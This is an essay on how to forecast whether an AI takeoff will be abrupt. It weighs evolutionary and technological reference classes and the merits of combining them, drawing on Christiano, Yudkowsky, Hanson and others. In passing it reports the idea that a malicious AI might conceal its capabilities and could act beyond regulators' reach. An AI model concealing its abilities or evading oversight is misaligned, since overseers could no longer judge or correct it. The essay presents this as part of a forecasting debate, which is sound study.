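# Combining multiple reference classes in forecasting AI takeoff

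## What takeoff forecasts predict, and what a reference class is

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the world changes as a result. People who expect one disagree about how abrupt it will be. Some expect years of visibly accelerating change, while others expect the world to look fairly ordinary until very late and then change almost at once. No takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters look at things that seem to resemble one. The two most common comparisons are the evolution of human intelligence, which looks sudden, and the development of ordinary technologies, most of which improve smoothly.

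Each comparison supplies a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the current one and uses to predict its outcome. The two classes give different predictions about takeoff. A forecaster who sees some merit in both has to decide whether and how to combine them, and whether combining them is a principled way to forecast or just avoids a choice between them.

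Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* why the speed of takeoff matters. In a gradual takeoff, people see it coming and can test systems that fall slightly short of human ability, governments have time to react, and many companies and states shape the outcome. In an abrupt takeoff, there is little warning, so researchers have to finish the safety work before the system exists, without comparable systems to test, and whoever builds it first may control what follows.

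### The test for an abrupt takeoff

The research group AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI's passage from being a small source of influence in the world to being an overwhelming one. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classes a takeoff as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The group acknowledges that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous, so two people watching the same events could date its start to different years.

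Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found a way around this that needs only figures for world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he predicted that output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff is gradual if he is right, and abrupt if the one-year doubling comes without a complete four-year doubling before it.

World output doubles about every 25 years by Alexander's figure, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. So in a gradual takeoff, the world economy still grows more than six times as fast as usual. Richard Ngo, who examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), notes that even this version is much faster than any mainstream view.

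The four-year doubling must also be "complete" before the one-year doubling starts, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which it doubles. If output grows by 5%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, it grows by a factor of 2.11 over the first four years, so a complete four-year doubling came first and the takeoff is gradual. If it instead grows by 3%, 3%, 3% and 30% before doubling, it grows by a factor of only 1.42 over those four years. The takeoff is then abrupt, even though people would almost certainly have noticed the year of 30% growth.

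The question to forecast, then, is whether takeoff will be abrupt. The answer is yes or no, so a forecaster can give it a probability. Although Christiano is the leading defender of the gradual view, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one-third, according to Alexander. The question applies only if a takeoff happens. If AI stalls and output never doubles at either speed, it has no answer, so the probability of any takeoff must be forecast separately.

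World output is an imperfect proxy for what AI can do. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at 1 unit and quadruples every year, while the rest stays at 99 units. Total output in successive years is then 100, 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the last year, after growing by less than two-thirds over the previous four. The test therefore classifies the takeoff as abrupt, even though the AI part grew by the same factor every year.

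Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the abrupt view, objects to the test for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his commentary on Christiano's essay and the argument that followed, he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. He thinks regulators and slow-moving institutions would keep useful but imperfect systems out of the economy, while a system powerful enough to ignore regulators would not have to wait. Alexander adds another of Yudkowsky's reasons, that an AI with bad intentions might hide how capable it was. Yudkowsky is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before a one-year doubling, if taking apart the solar system within days counts as one.

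A forecast of an "abrupt" takeoff can rest on a jump in ability, a lag between ability and its economic effects, or both. The comparison with evolution bears mainly on ability, which is one reason to be careful about using a fact about apes to estimate the probability of a change in world output.

### The comparison with evolution

The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees roughly seven million years ago. Animals had already been getting brainier for hundreds of millions of years, but had mostly gained better memory or a few more instincts. Then the human lineage acquired language, mathematics, guns and spaceships. The physical difference looks modest compared with the result. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that humans have about four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees and six times the prefrontal cortex, and judges that in many important respects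 they get more than four times the real-world return. Size alone does not seem to explain this. Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with little change in what the animals could do.

Yudkowsky's explanation is generality. Natural selection shaped the human brain for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brain could build a nuclear plant with some added culture and no new biology. Building one takes mastery of many fields that no ancestor encountered, and chimpanzees can't do it because they lack whatever carries over from one field to another. Since natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time, he argues, some fairly compact change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up an enormous number of domains at once. AI developers might come across a similar change,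 in which case systems that fall just short of it could have little or no economic value.

Alexander also gives a timing argument, though he calls the comparison very unlikely and forced. If evolutionary history starts with the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, then the seven million years between chimpanzee-level and human-level intelligence are 1.4% of it. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4% of its history up to 2022 is about one year. By this calculation, only a year would separate chimpanzee-level from human-level AI, and since a chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, the takeoff would be abrupt. The two histories need not run at proportional speeds, so the calculation is better as an illustration than as evidence. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper makes a stronger observation about pace, that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times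 as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so selection on hominid brains did not run into steeply rising difficulty.

### The comparison with technology

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff begins with the claim that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. He also claims that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast as the better one would produce. If both claims hold, AI has very large effects before it has overwhelming ones, and the four-year doubling has time to happen.

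The history of technology gives this some support. The Industrial Revolution barely shows as a break on a graph of British output, and Alexander describes the curve as a smooth exponential. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson used the same history to argue that inventions built on one another over decades and that no single moment should be called industrialisation. Computing hardware has followed regular doubling laws, with doubling times of one to three years.

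Chess programs are perhaps the clearest example, because they went from below human level to far above it on a numerical scale. According to Yudkowsky's 2013 summary, an unchanged program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises roughly linearly as computing power grows exponentially. Software also improved. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was rated around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. This gain of about 500 points on about a fifth of the computing power came through steady improvement.

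Yudkowsky does not accept that technology as a whole behaves like this. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Some inventions have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. At 0.999 the reaction dies away and at 1.001 it grows without outside help, so a tiny change in design makes an enormous change in output. Christiano treats nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. Both men agree that some technologies develop abruptly, but they disagree about how common such cases are and whether AI is likely to be one.

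### Was evolution selecting for usefulness?

Christiano admits that the chimpanzee comparison is awkward for him, but he argues that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Those abilities overlapped only slightly with what a chimpanzee needed to survive and breed, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for a very long time. Selection also has no foresight, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when the whole group would gain a great deal. When circumstances changed and the neglected abilities began to help individuals survive and breed, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness all along and will make easy improvements as they go. Alexander compares the evolutionary case to a company that designs brilliant products for years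 without a sales department, then sees its revenue jump when it hires salespeople, but only because it had neglected an obvious step.

Christiano also argues that the human case can provide only limited evidence that intelligence is inherently jumpy. Suppose that intelligence is an ordinary technology, one that improves smoothly when somebody is trying to improve it. Suppose also that his story about selection had a one-in-three chance of being true beforehand (an invented figure) and that, if true, it would produce a leap like the human one. Then a leap had at least a one-in-three chance of happening even though intelligence is ordinary. If intelligence is inherently jumpy, the leap was at most certain, so observing it can favour "jumpy" over "ordinary" by a factor of three at most. In general, the limit is one divided by the prior probability of the story.

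Yudkowsky argues that this prior is too high, because theories built to explain away the few data points that contradict a view often don't deserve much probability. If the story's prior is one in fifty instead, the limit on the update rises to a factor of fifty, which is hardly a limit. He also objects that the story gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but no account of how returns to intelligence behave, leaving smoothness as the default. He thinks we know more than that, because humans show that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can generalise very widely, however selection produced it, and AI developers could find something similar.

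He concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim at generality, since the process that produced humans and chimpanzees did not. In 2021 he also granted that the usual way of training neural networks picks up shallow patterns over very wide domains, and so follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

Christiano's explanation depends on two claims, which Ngo examines in his post. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that humans will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first a 50% probability and the second 30%, and warned strongly that these numbers were rough. If the claims were independent, which he does not say they are, the probability that both are true would be only 15%. His doubts about the first claim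 come partly from work on cultural transmission. When each copy of a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of copies lasts about ten steps on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. Culture may therefore have become useful quite suddenly once other mental skills had improved enough, which would explain the leap without assuming that natural selection had overlooked simple changes.

Human developers overlook things too. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. And because the training process determines the details of a modern system more than any engineer does, developers may aim for usefulness and get something else. Ngo finds Christiano's explanation plausible but far from fully convincing, while Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry too much weight. These judgements are compatible,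 because the explanation is a good reason to give the evolution class less weight but a much weaker reason to discard it.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Both sides are informally using a method that psychologists and planners have formalized. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people who predict from the details of a single case should correct their predictions using the record of similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called predicting from the details the "inside view" and predicting from the record the "outside view". Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrates the difference with Christmas shopping. People tend to be far too optimistic about when they will finish, and picturing where and how they will shop makes their estimates worse. Their estimates improve if they recall when they finished last year.

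Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases similar to the present one.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the present case in that distribution.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, described an early use of reference class forecasting in 2006. The promoters of a second tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of about £255 million and added roughly a quarter for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. The reference class was past rail projects. Based on their record, planners who wanted an even chance of staying within budget should add 40% to their base estimate, and those who would accept only a one-in-five risk of an overrun should add 57%. These percentages didn't depend on the tram line's route, contractors or ground conditions. For Edinburgh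 they gave totals of about £357 million and £400 million. The promoters' figure was below both, so judging by earlier projects, it was more likely than not to be too low.

For takeoff, the middle step is simpler because the outcome is yes or no, so the distribution reduces to one number, the share of cases in the class that were abrupt. The difficulty lies in choosing the class and judging whether AI is a typical member of it.

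### The reference class problem

Any single case belongs to many classes, and the classes have different frequencies. This is the reference class problem. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by the forecaster David Manheim, illustrates it by considering how long Kim Jong Un might live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68, while Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A forecaster could use either the nation or the family. The national class could also be limited to men who had reached 37, Kim's age at the time, because life expectancy at birth includes people who died in childhood. Dictators might be a better class, or dictators of small countries. A still narrower class, dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, fits Kim closely but has no other members.

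The choice of reference class can matter more than everything else in a forecast. A commenter under Manheim's post recalls a public forecasting question on whether Ghislaine Maxwell would be alive on 1 January 2021. Another forecaster had started from actuarial tables for American women of 58, which gave a 0.3% chance of death, and thought 10% was far too high. The commenter thought the tables were a poor starting point because natural causes were not the main danger she faced. The two numbers differ by a factor of more than thirty, and more data on American women of 58 would not close the gap.

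The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of the reference class problem. These include frequentism, on which a probability is a frequency within some class, and subjectivism, on which it is a person's degree of belief. In his view, some variants of these interpretations escape the problem, but only by becoming so uninformative that they no longer explain why probabilities should guide anyone's inferences or actions.

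The obvious remedy, using the class that takes in all the relevant evidence, can be circular. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that with a person's lifespan it is unclear which evidence is relevant until one appeals to probabilities, which the class was supposed to supply.

Insurers also have to choose among reference classes, but they have records of millions of deaths, so they can test different classifications, see which predicted best and set their prices accordingly. Forecasters can't do this for takeoff, because no takeoff has run its course and there is no record to show whether evolution or technology is the better guide. They can test each class only on its own kind of case, which doesn't show which kind AI belongs to.

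The evolution class also contains, strictly speaking, only one case. Its outcome was abrupt, which gives a frequency of 100%, but one case is too few to support that estimate. Ngo looked for other evolutionary jumps and found the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion plausible candidates. He also considered invasive species and runaway sexual selection, but thought it more reasonable to describe those as changes in what selection favors than as sudden gains in fitness within a given environment. Each added case makes the class larger but less like the arrival of general intelligence, which is what made the class interesting.

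The technology class has many members, but people disagree about what belongs in it. Yudkowsky would treat cases such as the first aircraft and the first nuclear weapons as central, but Christiano would treat them as exceptions. The choice of class therefore largely determines the forecast. Manheim guesses that Hanson would class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital, and that Yudkowsky would class it as evolving intelligence, sped up. The first description fitted AI better in 2020 than it does now. Such arguments easily turn into reference class tennis, in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one of its own.

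## Whether to pick one reference class, combine several, or use none

Before counting cases, a forecaster has to decide whether to rely on the single reference class that seems best, weight several classes, or set classes aside and reason about what would cause an abrupt takeoff. Each option has serious arguments for and against it.

### Reference class tennis

Scott Alexander illustrates reference class tennis with an imaginary debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A gradualist says that AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. An opponent says that it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The gradualist then calls AI an invention like the computer, which took decades to become useful. The opponent compares it instead to the nuclear bomb, an invention that went from impossible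 to destroying cities in a single day. They end up comparing AI to a turtle, because it will sit inside a hard case, and to a tiger, because it is dangerous. Alexander argues that AI can be compared with so many things that either side can get any result.

The exchange about inventions is the most instructive part, because both players are by then using the same class and still disagree.

In the real debate, Yudkowsky's preferred examples included Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the step from apes to humans. He also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano preferred the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output. He replied that, at the time of AlphaGo, too few people were interested in AI to fill in the steps that would have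 made progress look continuous. With trillions of dollars invested, he would expect far fewer such jumps. This answer is reasonable and can be partly tested as investment grows. But a debater who can explain why each awkward case is untypical can also prolong the argument for a long time.

Alexander thinks both men tried hard to avoid reference class tennis and that neither entirely succeeded. Yudkowsky kept using these comparisons even though he had listed most of them in his 2013 paper and concluded that they contradicted one another too much to settle anything.

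### Relying on one proven class

Robin Hanson would restrict which comparisons a forecaster may use. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he preferred to speak of abstractions, meaning categories and concepts that leave out most of a case's detail. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, published that November, he argued that making any prediction requires ignoring some information in favour of more relevant information. An abstraction succeeds if it keeps the details that matter. Two weeks later, in a post that MinibearRex (2012) summarises, he added that people should avoid inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things, and should first show that an abstraction is useful on things close at hand.

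Hanson's reason for this rule, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), was that new mechanisms and theories are very easy to generate. People can check them only in areas they know well, so a distant subject is the worst place to try out a new idea. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeats this as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests checking abstractions either by collecting examples and seeing which of an abstraction's claims hold for them, or by looking for patterns in the examples first and then seeing which abstractions fit.

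For AI, Hanson's reference class is past changes in the rate of economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition lasting roughly a decade some time in the next few centuries. Afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with his figure of every fifteen years now. If the growth rate rises by a constant percentage in each year of that decade, output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is gradual. Relying on this one class has the advantage of giving a definite answer about whether takeoff is gradual.

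Hanson prefers categories that a substantial community working on related problems has already found useful, though he does not claim that there is one true analogy. His rule excludes a good deal of reference class tennis, since nobody has found "things with hard cases" a useful category for predicting speed. It also seems to favour the technology class. Economists and historians have applied the concepts of innovation and growth to a great many cases, while the leap from apes to humans has no such record as a guide to things that people build.

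Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that Hanson was reasoning about causes without admitting it. To group self-improving AI with farming and industry, a forecaster must already have some idea of what made farming and industry matter. Choosing the group is therefore an inside view, even if the forecaster then uses the group's record as an outside view. Someone with a different idea of the causes will choose a different group, and Yudkowsky wanted both people to state their ideas openly.

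David Manheim came to a similar conclusion from his experience as a forecaster. In *Multitudinous outside views*, he says that models of the world determine reference classes. His clearest example is Tesla's share price, which was $1,800 in August 2020 but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year. A forecaster who used the past year's prices as the reference class would have thought the current price nearly impossible, and other car makers' shares would have been an even worse guide. Manheim wanted to use traders' estimate of future price movements, which can be inferred from option prices, but this hardly looks like a reference class.

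Checking abstractions is still useful despite Yudkowsky's reply, because a concept that has worked for farms and factories is more likely to work than one that has never worked for anything. But people can check concepts only against nearby cases, so Hanson's rule does not show whether a concept will work for AI.

### Using no class at all

Yudkowsky agrees that reference class forecasting beats detailed planning when a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people tend to be too optimistic about it. He thinks the method fails for things with new causes, because people then argue about which historical cases are similar and what follows from them. For these, he instead recommends what he calls the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence is clearly lopsided.

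One example is an argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that Yudkowsky describes as partly hypothetical. Kurzweil expected computing hardware to keep improving at its usual rate even after machines became far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky asked him whether minds that ran a million times faster than ours, doing a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of hardware. The trend existed because human researchers put in a certain amount of thought, so there is no good reason to expect the same trend if the amount of thought changes greatly. Dividing a year and a half by a million gives about 47 seconds, but that isn't a credible estimate, because factories and experiments would not speed up by the same factor. The argument supports expecting faster progress than before, but not any particular rate.

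This is also why Yudkowsky objects to forecasts that use one class. Muehlhauser reports his complaint that everyone who takes an outside view seems to find a different class and get a different answer, and that the answers are often more specific than anyone's knowledge can justify. His example was a forecast that the next phase of economic growth will have a doubling time between a month and a year. Two or three earlier changes in growth, however carefully measured, can't support a range that narrow for something nobody has seen.

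In an exchange that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson took him to be saying that nothing is similar enough to the new event for analogy to be useful. Hanson thought people could still apply abstractions that have worked on other events. His warning that people easily invent mechanisms applies especially to the weak inside view, because a causal story about a takeoff can be vivid, internally consistent and wrong, and we have no past takeoff to check it against.

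Alexander made the narrower complaint that if Yudkowsky wants to give up analogies, he should stop bringing up chimpanzees, which he does "quite a lot". Yudkowsky's partial defence is that he uses the human case as an observation that puts a lower bound on what a given amount of improvement in a brain can achieve. On this account, evolution is evidence about how intelligence works, and no one has to put AI in the same reference class as evolution. The distinction is fair, but forecasters still have to decide how far a fact about brains applies to machines.

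According to Muehlhauser, an outside view works best when past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one, and an inside view works best when people understand the causal structure well and have few similar cases to consult. Takeoff fits neither description, since people dispute which cases are similar and nobody understands the causes well.

Muehlhauser's example of an inside view that worked also turned out to be less clear than he first presented it. The speed of single processors had grown on a regular schedule for decades, but the growth stopped in 2004 because chips could no longer get rid of their heat, as somebody who understood the physics might have foreseen. Muehlhauser later asked a researcher to check the industry's official roadmaps, and the researcher described the results in the comments under his post. The roadmaps included warnings of a possible wall between 2003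 and 2005, and their timing for the main bottlenecks was quite accurate. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop, and the editions from 2001 to 2005 still contained speed targets that proved far too high. So even in a field with well-understood physics, the inside view gave a good warning but not a firm forecast.

Another problem with the weak inside view is that its conclusions are meant to stay loose and qualitative, so people who need a probability of an abrupt takeoff can't get one from it. Yudkowsky might reply that a made-up number is no better than none, which is close to the strongest objection to combining reference classes.

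### Weighting several classes and adjusting

Muehlhauser proposes consulting many outside views and weighting them by how relevant they seem. For example, someone choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco could consult online reviews, a friend's opinion, and their own usual preference for Asian food, weighting each by how well it tends to predict an enjoyable meal. Muehlhauser notes that Nate Silver forecasts elections this way and that venture capitalists judge new companies similarly. The most accurate political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study did the same. Tetlock called them foxes because they drew on many ideas, unlike hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. In Manheim's version, hedgehogs know one reference class and foxes consult many hedgehogs.

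After combining, the forecaster may still adjust the result. Suppose the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour. The outside views leave this out, so the visitor should expect to enjoy dinner less than the combined estimate implies. In a takeoff forecast, the obvious reason to adjust is that AI systems can help design their successors, which hominid brains and steam engines could not do. Muehlhauser allows such adjustments by people who know something about the subject and are very careful.

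The argument for combining reference classes in takeoff forecasts is mostly that any one class could be misleading. Someone who relies entirely on the technology class, and finds few abrupt cases in it, will put the chance of an abrupt takeoff near zero. That forecast depends completely on AI being a typical technology, which people dispute. Giving the evolution class some weight limits the error if the technology class turns out to be a bad guide. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about specificity, because a forecast based on classes with different outcomes usually covers a wider range than one based on a single class.

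In Muehlhauser's examples, people learn from experience how much weight to give each source. Someone who often eats out learns whether to trust the friend or the reviews more, and election forecasters can compare polls with results. Takeoff forecasters have no such record, so they have to set their weights some other way.

### Whether combining dodges the choice

Critics of combining argue that it moves the dispute from classes to weights without making it any easier to settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evolution class gives a 90% chance of an abrupt takeoff and the technology class gives 10%. A forecaster who weights them equally gets 50%, and one who gives evolution a quarter of the weight gets 30%. A suitable weight can produce any forecast from 10% to 90%. Someone who already believed Christiano's one-third could recover it by giving evolution a weight of about 29%. If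 they chose that weight by intuition, the arithmetic would only make their existing belief look like a calculation.

Equal weights do not avoid this, because they depend on how the forecaster lists the classes. If a forecaster splits technology into electricity, computing and industrial machinery, and each still gives 10%, going from two classes to four lowers the equally weighted forecast from 50% to 30%, although nobody has learned anything new. A commenter under Manheim's post pointed out that the set of possible classes seems to have no clear boundary, so it is hard to have a well-founded opinion about how to weight them. The classes that come to mind also depend on the forecaster's past experience. The commenter therefore advised being less certain about the weights, though how much less is a matter of judgement.

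In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes the habit of applying some outside-view methods, adding inside-view methods if one feels expert enough, and then weighting them all by intuition. He says many people seem to think good forecasters work this way, and admits he did it himself until shortly before writing the post. As he reads the evidence, Tetlock did not advise this, and the forecasting tournaments did not show that good forecasters do it. One of his examples of honest phrasing describes giving a compelling model only 50% weight "to stay foxy", which illustrates that such weights may have little justification.

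He also objects to what people average. A proper reference class has many members that closely resemble the case at hand, whereas an analogy can rest on few cases and weaker similarities. Kokotajlo thinks people often call analogies reference classes, which gives them credibility that only real reference class forecasting has earned. His example of a sentence expressing an analogy describes being torn between "thinking of AI as a technology vs. as a new intelligent species", which are nearly the two classes in the takeoff debate. If he is right, a forecaster who averages them may be averaging two analogies, and the result would look more precise than it is. This concern applies more strongly to evolution, which has a single central case, than to technology, which at least has many members.

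Kokotajlo opens his post by quoting someone who said that any attempt to understand a takeoff must use outside views, because no one has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

Kokotajlo is not against using reference classes and thinks that every method he lists has its place, but he wants people to drop the term "outside view" and name the method they are using. A critical reviewer replied that misuse is a weak reason to abandon a useful concept, and that asking people what they mean by it would be enough. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice very sensible but stood by his own.

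A good reply to the charge of dodging is that a forecaster who relies on one class has also chosen weights, 100% for that class and 0% for the others, and usually by intuition too. Combining classes makes the weights visible, so people can argue about them. If one person gives evolution a weight of 25% and another gives it 60%, the invented figures above yield forecasts of 30% and 58%, and both can see that they disagree only about the weight. If they had instead agreed on the weight but disagreed about how many technologies were abrupt, they would need a different argument. Muehlhauser recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" for a similar reason. In his experience, "the" can stop a conversation, while speaking of several views encourages people to discuss how much weight each should have. Explicit weights also let other people check whether a forecaster uses them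 consistently or changes them whenever the answer is unwelcome.

The reply does not explain how anyone would find out that a weight was wrong. People need evidence to revise explicit weights, and much of the evidence that arrives before a takeoff is likely to fit both views. Alexander describes Christiano as believing that everything will grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky as believing that everything will grow at a steady rate until people suddenly die. These two worlds look the same until it is too late to benefit from knowing which one it was. Forecasters can make weights less arbitrary, for example by fixing them before calculating the result, but that does not make them accurate.

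Manheim recommends consulting several models but doubts that weights are the right answer. When a commenter asked him how to weight reference classes, he replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a forecaster really needs a good model in which to use the classes. In the Tesla case, if a forecaster treats the price as a random walk, the useful history is how much prices move, and the exact choice of class matters much less. Another commenter, who had hoped to learn how to choose between outside views, offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year.

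For takeoff, Manheim's advice would mean working out what makes progress abrupt, then using history to estimate how often those conditions hold. This is harder than picking weights, but it would make combining classes principled, because the weight on each class would depend on a claim about how AI resembles it, and others could dispute that claim. If the forecaster can't state such a claim, the critics are right that combining has postponed the choice of reference class.

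### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Experts have continued to argue for one class or the other. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. They reject both the utopian and the dystopian visions of AI for tending to treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In effect, they argue for the technology class and against something close to the evolution class.

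A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains the reasoning. It describes a long chain of steps between an improvement in AI's abilities and its effect on society. Developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change. It argues that the effects will be gradual even if abilities improve quickly, because the benefits and risks arrive when people deploy a system. It also says that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to this view, nor a breakthrough less. A forecaster who accepts this should adjust the weight on the normal-technology comparison according to how fast people and institutions take up AI, rather than according to test scores.

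*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and calls this the biggest disagreement between the two sides. Much of the rest of the exchange is about which past cases show how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting which offenders will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project answers that courts and hospitals are the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

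Reference class tennis can also happen within the technology class, where both sides read the same numbers in opposite ways. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use measure importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which a national average would barely reflect.

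Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says that its model contains no discontinuities. Its members compare their forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A curve with no jumps can still count as an abrupt takeoff by the test of doubling times, so evidence that technologies improve smoothly does not settle whether takeoff will be abrupt.

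Narayanan and Kapoor also object to combining for a reason unrelated to the source of the weights. They regard their view and AI 2027 as two coherent pictures of how technology affects society, and warn that people who mix them risk "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. This is a good argument against a blended story that treats AI as partly like electricity and partly like a new species, and so predicts a medium-speed takeoff. It does not rule out a weighted average of probabilities. If one picture or the other is wholly right, giving each a 50% chance is a sensible way to express doubt about which one it is, and does not imply a world halfway between them. The warning matters most when a forecaster takes one part of a picture, such as very fast self-improvement, and adds it to the other without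 checking that they fit.

Other critics question how informative the word "normal" is. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan's comments as describing a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, "normal" is a poor name for it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer, from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually, that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. The effects may well be gradual at first, but the change could still be different in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly disown the inference, since they say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal, and only think that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies.

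People who accept the technology class also disagree about which cases belong in it. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification, which took decades to raise productivity, a good comparison for AI. But he would give equal weight to the long productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early.

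*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post from May 2026, accepts the comparison with past technological revolutions and draws a bleak forecast from it. Farming brought more food, but also around ten thousand years of worse health. Industrialisation harmed many of the people it first affected, through factory deaths, pollution and disease, and its bad phase lasted closer to a hundred years. If the bad phase for AI shrinks by the same factor again, it would last about one year, and the harm could be concentrated in that time. Two cases are very little to extrapolate from, and the post says that its longer list of harmful revolutions came from a leading question to ChatGPT. Vaccines and sanitation are counterexamples, since they helped people almost at once.

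The forecast is about who gets hurt rather than how quickly output doubles, so it gives no direct probability of an abrupt takeoff. It does show that two people can agree that AI is a technology and still expect very different things, depending on which outcome they look up in the record. The post also raises the question of whether the arrival of a smarter species would be a better reference class than technological revolutions. According to the post, even if technological revolutions are the right class, there have been so few, and they differ so much, that a forecaster's views about what is changing could easily outweigh the historical record.

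## Building each class and getting a probability from it

A forecaster who decides to combine classes needs one probability from each of them. Getting it takes five steps:

1. Write a membership rule that would let a stranger decide whether a case belongs, without knowing how the case turned out.
2. List every case that meets the rule, including the dull ones.
3. Define "abrupt" once, and use that definition for every case in every class.
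4. Count the cases and the abrupt ones among them.
5. Turn the count into a probability.

The forecaster sets the rule for which cases belong in the class before listing them, because people remember dramatic inventions best. Someone who lists technologies from memory will think of the atomic bomb sooner than the capacity of undersea cables, which grew smoothly.

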